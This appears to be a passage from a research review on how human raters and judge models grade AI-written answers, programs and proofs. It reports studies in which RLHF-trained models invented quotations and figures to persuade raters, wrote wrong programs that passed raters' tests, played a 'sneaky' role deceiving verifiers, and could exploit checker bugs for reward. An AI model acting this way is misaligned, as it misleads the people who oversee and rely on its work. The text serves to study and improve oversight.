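Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The original model supported the wrong answer with general remarks about publishing, while the trained model supported it with invented quotations and figures for the gains to the British and American economies. A rater cited those figures as a reason to agree.

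The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a contradiction that raters easily noticed. After training, the model defended one answer throughout, and its errors were more often subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

In programming, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. Raters often started by checking for code that would fail in unusual cases, for example by reading past the end of a list. In one problem, the program had to work out whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked back two places in the queue without checking that those places existed, and the rater saw the mistake at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided that mistake and passed five tests that the rater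 wrote.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but some from the trained model passed every test the rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed at least one of the rater's tests.

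Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. An earlier method could identify flawed programs almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%) when a model had been deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. On the new model, a similar method did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that unintentional errors leave no signal in the model's internal activity.

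### Time limits, pay and the stand-in reward

The time limit makes the question-answering results a poor guide to careful grading. A 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read, five times longer than the raters had. Even before the model was trained on approval, they were wrong about more than 40% of the answers, and guessing would give 50%. The change in their error rate is therefore more informative than the rate itself. Someone grading a proof has the whole argument on the page and may spend an hour on it, so the model's training might have a smaller effect on their grading. However, Wen and colleagues note that much public preference data comes from users who spend about a minute on each comparison.

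The pay scheme distorted the raters' stated confidence. For programs, a correct verdict given with 100% confidence paid $9 and a wrong one $1. With 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and answering "unsure" paid $2. If q is the rater's chance of being right, the expected payments are:

100% confidence: 9q + (1 − q) = 1 + 8q

75% confidence: 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

Full confidence pays more whenever q is above one sixth, so even a rater who was guessing should have claimed to be certain. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to discourage "unsure" and that the confidence figures are not true probabilities. But the scheme paid more for a correct verdict than a wrong one, and it applied equally to both versions of the model. It might have raised false acceptances for both, because "unsure" counted as a rejection, but it can't easily explain why they increased after training.

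The stand-in reward for programs is a more serious limitation. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But rewarding only simple tests built the raters' blind spot into the reward. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a policy is trained on a reward with that blind spot, but not how closely a reward model fitted to real verdicts would reproduce it.

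### Whether the models could see the evidence

The most damaging criticism is that the models did not see the full passages during training on the question-answering task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model saw the passage at all. The policy saw only the beginning, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o judged that in 86–88% of cases the shortened text contained too little information to answer the question.

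The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, which makes it right about half the time however persuasive its arguments become. They say the paper does not mention these restrictions. A table in its appendix does list the models' inputs without the passage, but the text never discusses the omission.

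Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that missing information was entirely responsible for the policy gaining reward while losing accuracy. Their comparison run does not support this. When they used the new model and prompts but still withheld the passage, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. The missing passage therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to be right, but does not fully explain the original result. A policy whose accuracy stays at chance could also still be learning to persuade. Testing that would require human raters, and they did not repeat the human part of the study.

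A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because the study was meant to show how flawed supervision can lead a model to mislead people. They hid the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and they note that researchers often shorten inputs when computing power is limited. They also never rewarded deception directly. A commenter objected that the paper had presented its method as standard practice and that other researchers cite it as a natural example.

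The objection is fair, because an ordinary reward model is given the whole prompt. The question-answering results are better read as showing what can happen when a reward model cannot check the evidence. They could still be relevant to proofs, because a reward model that is given every line of a proof but can't follow the argument also has to rely on how convincing it looks.

This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not run corrected training for programming, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect there.

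No study seems to have repeated the human comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Palod and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong answers from R1, but did not compare R1 with an earlier stage of its training.

### Judge models and stronger writers

Judge models are also worse at detecting errors by more capable models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

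To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved incorrectly at least once. The judge already accepted correct solutions at a high rate, which rose slightly when stronger models wrote them, so it became more lenient overall. But leniency probably doesn't explain everything. If that rate had risen from 95% to 99%, for example, d′, which measures how well the judge tells correct solutions from wrong ones, would still have fallen from about 2.1 to 1.4.

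Weak models more often made surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Wen and colleagues saw a similar change after training even though their policy had not become more accurate, so an argument can become more coherent without becoming more correct.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B as judges to filter out wrong solutions. GPT-4o was clearly better when weaker models wrote the solutions, but its advantage shrank as those models improved, because both judges missed more of the errors.

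The drop from 68% to 17% compares two different models, so it does not show how a judge's performance changes as one policy is trained. The judge and the stronger writer are both Qwen models and may miss the same errors. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the drop. A key that is wrong for 1% of problems would account for a tenth of the apparent errors from a model marked wrong 10% of the time, but only a fiftieth of those from a model marked wrong half the time.

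Gupta and Joshi report more direct evidence that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In one of the studies they survey, a step-scoring reward model lost accuracy during training. This fits the earlier result that 43% of a policy's gain in reward vanished on rephrasing. But they note that nobody has directly measured how often a policy produces errors it can exploit as training proceeds.

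### Better judges from expert labels

Human labels can also make errors easier to catch if developers use them to train a judge model. Dekoninck and colleagues used 1,733 proofs labelled by their experts to train the 8-billion-parameter judge described earlier. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. With a majority vote over five attempts, it reached 88.1%, the same as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

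The labels came from experts who followed written rules, not from raters who had three minutes. Training also rewarded the judge for agreeing with a verdict, so a more persuasive style alone would not have raised its reward. The judge would still have learned any mistakes the experts shared.

The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar material. On 560 undergraduate-level proofs from the Putnam competition, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%. The margins of error overlap, so the gain could be due to chance, though Dekoninck and colleagues consider it notable. The same difficulty may arise when developers use such a judge to train a policy, since the policy's new proofs will gradually become less like those the experts labelled. The judge would then need new expert labels, especially for proofs it accepts.

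### Training for checkability

Another approach is to reward a model for writing solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a large model, the prover, to play two roles against a smaller judge model, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the prover's earlier solutions.
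2. In its helpful role, the prover earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier.
3. In its sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong but convince the verifier.
4. The next verifier trains on these new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

In the helpful role, a wrong solution always gets a lower reward than a correct one, however convincing it is. The sneaky role produces errors that the current verifier misses, so the next verifier can learn to catch them. In ordinary training on approval, nobody identifies those errors, and the policy keeps its reward for them.

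The training made the helpful solutions easier for people to check, even though only the small verifier was used to train the prover. Over successive rounds, people working under a time limit judged these solutions more accurately, but they became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, which were written to deceive.

Kirchner and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers alone made solutions hard for people to evaluate. This differs from the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because a solution can be hard to check without being misleading. For example, when Wen and colleagues trained question-answering models on true correctness, raters often found the explanations unconvincing and answered "unsure".

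Training the prover to be checkable lowered its accuracy to about 60%, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by training one model, the solver, to find the right answer and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the same answer. If the solver is wrong, the translator has to defend a wrong answer, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that its task is then to trick the verifier, as in the sneaky role. The training reward only partly discourages this. Among rewrites of a wrong answer that the verifier scores above average, more convincing ones get a lower reward, but any rewrite scored below average gets an even lower one.

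On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate. A single model trained in roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues describe reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that this model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The translations generally became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. They also used small, old models.

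Both methods need an answer key to decide which solutions are correct. A solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument therefore counts as correct, and the verifier may learn to accept the same error in other solutions. For problems that ask only for a proof, experts or a reliable judge model would have to judge the solutions instead.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a method that does not require every reward to be accurate. During training, the model receives a label for how strict its evaluator is, and afterwards it receives a label for a strict evaluator. In a test of whether models wrongly agree, the false-positive rate fell from 47.9% with ordinary training to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the method failed in three of nine runs. If the false-positive rate stayed near 47% in those three, it averaged about 9% in the other six.

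## Labelling procedures that catch more errors

Developers can also catch more errors by changing how raters and judge models read outputs, whichever model wrote them. A procedure that finds more errors may reject more correct proofs too, so its value depends on how often it does each and how long it takes.

### Pointing the reader to possible errors

Raters for the Open Proof Corpus used lists of possible issues written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The model was told to flag gaps and missing steps but not to give a verdict, so the raters still had to decide whether each suspected problem was real. They reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors, but Dekoninck and colleagues did not measure either gain.

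The lists did not significantly change how often the raters agreed with o4-mini. This suggests that the lists did not bias the raters, but also that they changed few verdicts. If raters had caught many more of the errors that o4-mini notices, they should have agreed with it more often. The team still withheld the lists when o4-mini selected the best of several proofs, because it would otherwise have influenced both the selection and the grade.

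Another aid is to show the rater arguments for and against an answer. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but their overall accuracy was no higher than that of people who saw the model's reasoning. The two-sided explanations helped most when participants doubted that they could solve the problem themselves, so experts may gain less. These explanations also add work, because the rater has to examine and dismiss objections to correct answers.

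Critique models comment on another model's work, such as a summary or a program. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into model-written programs and describe each bug, then trained a critique model on these examples. It caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone.

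Kong and colleagues later applied a similar idea to proofs. They rewarded one version of their judge model only for correct verdicts, and another for both correct verdicts and reasons that matched the experts' notes. On 94 held-out proofs, rewarding the reasons raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, while the share of valid proofs accepted hardly changed (65.5% to 66.1%). That raises d′ from 0.85 to 1.00, so the judge did not simply become stricter. But with so few proofs, the difference could be due to chance.

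Reference solutions made little difference to judge models' yes-or-no verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus. Ma and colleagues found that reference solutions helped somewhat when judge models gave scores from 0 to 7, and that marking schemes helped more. The table shows the average gap, in points, between two judge models' scores and the experts' scores.

| Material given to the judge model | o3 | GPT-5 |
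|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 |

One likely reason is that a reference solution shows a single correct route, while a marking scheme lists what a proof must contain, which makes omissions easier to notice. The materials also reduced leniency. Without either, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, but when it had both, its average error was close to zero. However, the experts had used the same schemes, so a judge model could agree with the experts by following a faulty scheme.

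### Reading a proof in smaller pieces

A judge model that reads a whole proof at once may miss the wrong step. A prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) makes this less likely by having the judge quote a few sentences at a time and check them for invalid inferences and missing justification until it reaches the end. The prompt also instructs the judge to pretend it knows little mathematics and to leave gaps unfilled, which should discourage it from silently repairing the proof.

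Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, divide the proof in stages:

1. The judge model checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, it examines each half closely.
3. If it still finds none, it examines each quarter, and so on up to a set limit.

The procedure rejects the proof as soon as a check finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and the first check usually catches obvious errors. Most of the extra checking therefore goes to proofs that look sound.

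With GPT-5-mini as the judge, three rounds raised the rejection rate for wrong proofs from about 66% to 81.6% on 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, but acceptance of correct proofs fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. These rates imply that the judge became much stricter (c moved from −0.49 to −0.07) but only slightly better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones (d′ rose from 1.80 to 1.94).

However, some of the apparent false rejections were errors in the human labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that the experts had given full marks but the judge models had rejected, and sorted the judges' objections into three groups.

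| Judge model | Critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 objections identified a critical error that the experts had missed. The true gain in d′ is therefore probably larger than the gain measured against the experts' labels. The reviewers knew what each judge had objected to and were testing their own method, so a blind review would be more convincing.

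This result also suggests having experts reread the proofs that a human rater accepted but a strong, strict judge rejected. These proofs are more likely to contain missed errors, including some that two human raters would both miss, whereas a second rater who reads a random sample spends much of the time on easy cases. With a weak judge such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly all of the time spent rereading would be wasted.

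Close reading can also make a judge too strict. Naik and colleagues found that a prompt requiring step-by-step evaluation made models reject many more correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its acceptance rate for correct proofs and its rejection rate for wrong ones, fell by 27.3%. The researchers suggest that a judge working step by step may miss how the overall structure of a proof resolves an apparent inconsistency.

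None of these experiments tested people reading passage by passage. Mathematicians seem to read line by line already, so the main benefit for them might come from having to write down why they accept each passage.

### Asking several different questions

Naik and colleagues noticed two common failures when judge models accepted wrong proofs. Some judges repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, while others invented the missing argument and gave the proof credit for it.

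The team had a coding agent search for prompts that would prevent these failures. It produced 12, each with a different approach, such as looking for counterexamples to every lemma or checking the conditions of every theorem. One prompt uses the judge's habit of inventing missing arguments by telling the judge to try to repair the proof, and to reject the proof if it needs repairs.

With these prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 known errors at least once. With the strictest prompt alone, it found only 108. GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the known errors, and the team checked only 15 of them, so the exact counts are uncertain. Individual prompts also led GPT-OSS-120B to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so they are unsuitable for labelling if one objection is enough to reject a proof.

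For labelling, the team therefore built a more balanced set of prompts. The judge answers a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and the procedure accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On the olympiad solutions described above, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of wrong proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones with this procedure. The team had used some of those solutions in its search for prompts, so results on other datasets are better evidence. On one other dataset, the balanced accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2%.

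Part of the improvement came from varying the prompts. Using the best single prompt 12 times gave worse results than the varied set, and merging all the instructions into one long prompt gave about the same results as an ordinary prompt.

### Accepting a proof only when every check accepts it

Taking a majority vote among repeated checks can discard the one check that found the error. Suppose a judge model detects a certain error in 30% of its attempts. In five independent attempts, a majority would detect it only 16% of the time, but at least one would detect it 83% of the time.

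Kong and colleagues therefore run their judge model eight times and accept a proof only if all eight attempts accept it. If each check independently accepts 50% of wrong proofs and 95% of valid ones, the results are:

wrong proofs accepted = 0.50⁸ ≈ 0.4%

valid proofs accepted = 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

The procedure would then catch almost every error, but it would also reject a third of the valid proofs. But if half of the wrong proofs pass every check, the procedure still accepts at least 50% of wrong proofs, no matter how many checks it uses.

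The eight checks were far from independent. A single check by the trained judge accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones. Eight independent checks at those rates would accept only about 19% of valid proofs and practically no invalid ones. The actual procedure accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and 15.0% of invalid ones. It rejected only slightly more valid proofs than a single check did, but it missed many of the errors that independent checks would have caught. d′ rose from 1.63 to 1.86, although on 94 proofs this gain amounts to only a few verdicts.

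Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine judge models carried about two independent votes. The original experiment, by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used models from seven families and tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Kohli calculated the effective number of votes from the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ:

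effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1/0.391). The nine-judge panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

The figure of two votes may not apply to proofs, because many of Kohli's items were ambiguous. When the judges jointly disagreed with the human majority, they may have shared a reasonable reading rather than made the same mistake. The result is still a good reason to measure how often judges miss the same errors before counting their agreement as strong evidence.

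Strict procedures also need a judge that recognises valid proofs, so Kong and colleagues added about 1,200 repaired proofs to their judge's training data. The models that had written the flawed proofs repaired them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the repairs. Any errors those two models missed entered the training data in proofs labelled valid, so experts should reread a sample of the repairs.

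### Measuring what a rater misses

Double grading shows how often two raters disagree, which sets a minimum for the number of wrong labels, but it can't reveal errors that both raters miss. A coordinator can detect such misses by seeding a rater's normal work with proofs that have known fatal errors, without identifying them to the rater. The share of these proofs that the rater accepts directly estimates the false acceptance rate. Adding proofs known to be valid gives the other rate needed to calculate d′ and c.

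Estimating how often a rater misses seeded errors takes a fair number of proofs. If the rater misses 20% of the errors, 50 seeded proofs give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and 200 give about 5.5. At 45 minutes a proof, 50 proofs would take nearly a working week.

The seeded errors also have to resemble those that models make. A changed sign may be much easier to find than an unproved claim that the whole argument depends on. Good candidates are real errors that raters missed but someone later found, such as the 27 critical errors Huang and colleagues identified. Seeding might also help with the loss of attention that Tanswell and Berg describe, because raters would find errors more often.

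Palod and colleagues came close to this design when they gave each participant four correct and four wrong answers. Their participants were not experts, though, and no one seems to have published miss rates for experts grading proofs with seeded errors.

Dekoninck and colleagues let raters decline a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted, and mark a verdict as uncertain in borderline cases. Raters marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain, but disagreements between raters imply that at least 4.8% of labels were wrong. Even if every uncertain label was wrong, more than a third of the wrong labels had not been marked as uncertain.

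If developers leave declined proofs out of the training data, training doesn't penalize a policy for writing proofs that are too convoluted to check. Treating declined proofs as rejections would discourage such writing, but would also penalize correct proofs that happened to go to a rater who couldn't check them. Sending declined proofs to a specialist avoids both problems but costs more.

### Formal proof as a source of labels

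A formal proof replaces the judgement of each step with a mechanical check. The author writes the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the rules. A proof with a missing case or a step justified only by "clearly" fails the check, however persuasive the text is.

This makes formal proof especially useful for finding omissions. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives an example. Fukui, a psychiatrist without a background in mathematics, had written a 60-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the argument without finding an error, and suggested writing it in Lean.

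After months of work with AI coding agents, Fukui could not complete one step of the argument. The manuscript had shown that certain expressions were not squares as polynomials, but the step needed their values never to be squares. The first claim does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square. To continue, Fukui had to state the second claim separately, and then saw that the manuscript never proved it.

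The kernel determines whether the formal statement is proved, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. An early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about where the zeta function equals zero, shows how subtle this check can be. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there. If that value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false even if the real one were true. Mathematicians showed that the value is not 0, and the current version explicitly excludes 1.

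Defective statements are common in collections of formal problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five such collections that reported 4,833 findings. The audit found empty statements, which lead to false acceptances because proving them means nothing, and statements that were impossible to prove, which lead to false rejections.

Formal checks can still provide useful rewards. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy's most common answer to a problem counted as correct only if a program could translate it into Lean and prove it. Training this way worked about as well as training with an answer key, with an average score of 35.40 compared with 35.56 for the answer key. Of the answers that passed the check, 84.5% were correct. Translation errors are a likely source of the wrong answers that passed, since Lean's kernel checks only the formal version.

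A formal proof of a statement does not validate every written argument for it. The false proof about primes in the first section has a true conclusion, which a program could prove in a different way. A formal proof can be used to label the written argument only if it follows the same steps, and someone has to check that it does. A failed translation is not enough to reject the argument, because the error may be in the translation.

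### Whether machine checking saves expert attention

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, including 162 papers checked in Lean. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that such releases waste expert attention, the scarcest resource in mathematics. Writing an argument now takes almost no effort, but reading and absorbing one takes as much as before. As they did with Alan Perlis in 1979, they argue that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising and using its proof.

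They give three reasons why formal checking does not solve this. First, experts must study the definitions, which can go wrong in unexpected ways. For example, under Euler's formula, a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2, but the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Second, the checker is software and can have bugs. In 2026, Lean accepted an invalid AI-written disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and an independent checker missed the error too. Third, nobody learns anything from an unreadable proof, even if it is correct.

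Fukui answers the 1979 essay by arguing that machine checking relieves experts only of checking the proof. People still decide what the formal statement should say before the proof arrives, and work to understand the proof afterwards. The main example is the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to referee. Within a day, other people had rerun the check, several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, and two Lean organisations had certified it. Experts had written and examined the formal statement years earlier.

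*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) takes a position closer to DeMillo and Lipton's, arguing that free proof checking changes the work of verification without reducing it. Experts who have 400 hours and need two hours per audit can audit 200 claims, whether machines produce 300 or 30,000. In one case, separating the statement from the proof made the material for experts 379 times shorter, but reading it still required expertise.

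The case for machine checking is stronger for labelling than for new mathematics. A label only has to be right, and even an unreadable proof can be labelled correctly. Experts can also reuse one audited formal statement of a problem to check every formal proof of it, including all the attempts a policy makes during training. This saves less work when the policy writes in ordinary language, because someone must then confirm that each argument was translated correctly.

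Bugs in the checker, however, are a greater risk in training. A mathematician may never encounter a flaw in the checker, but a policy that finds one earns a reward each time it uses it. Systematic false acceptance of this kind caused lasting damage in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Running several independent checkers reduces the risk unless they share the flaw, as two did with the Collatz proof.
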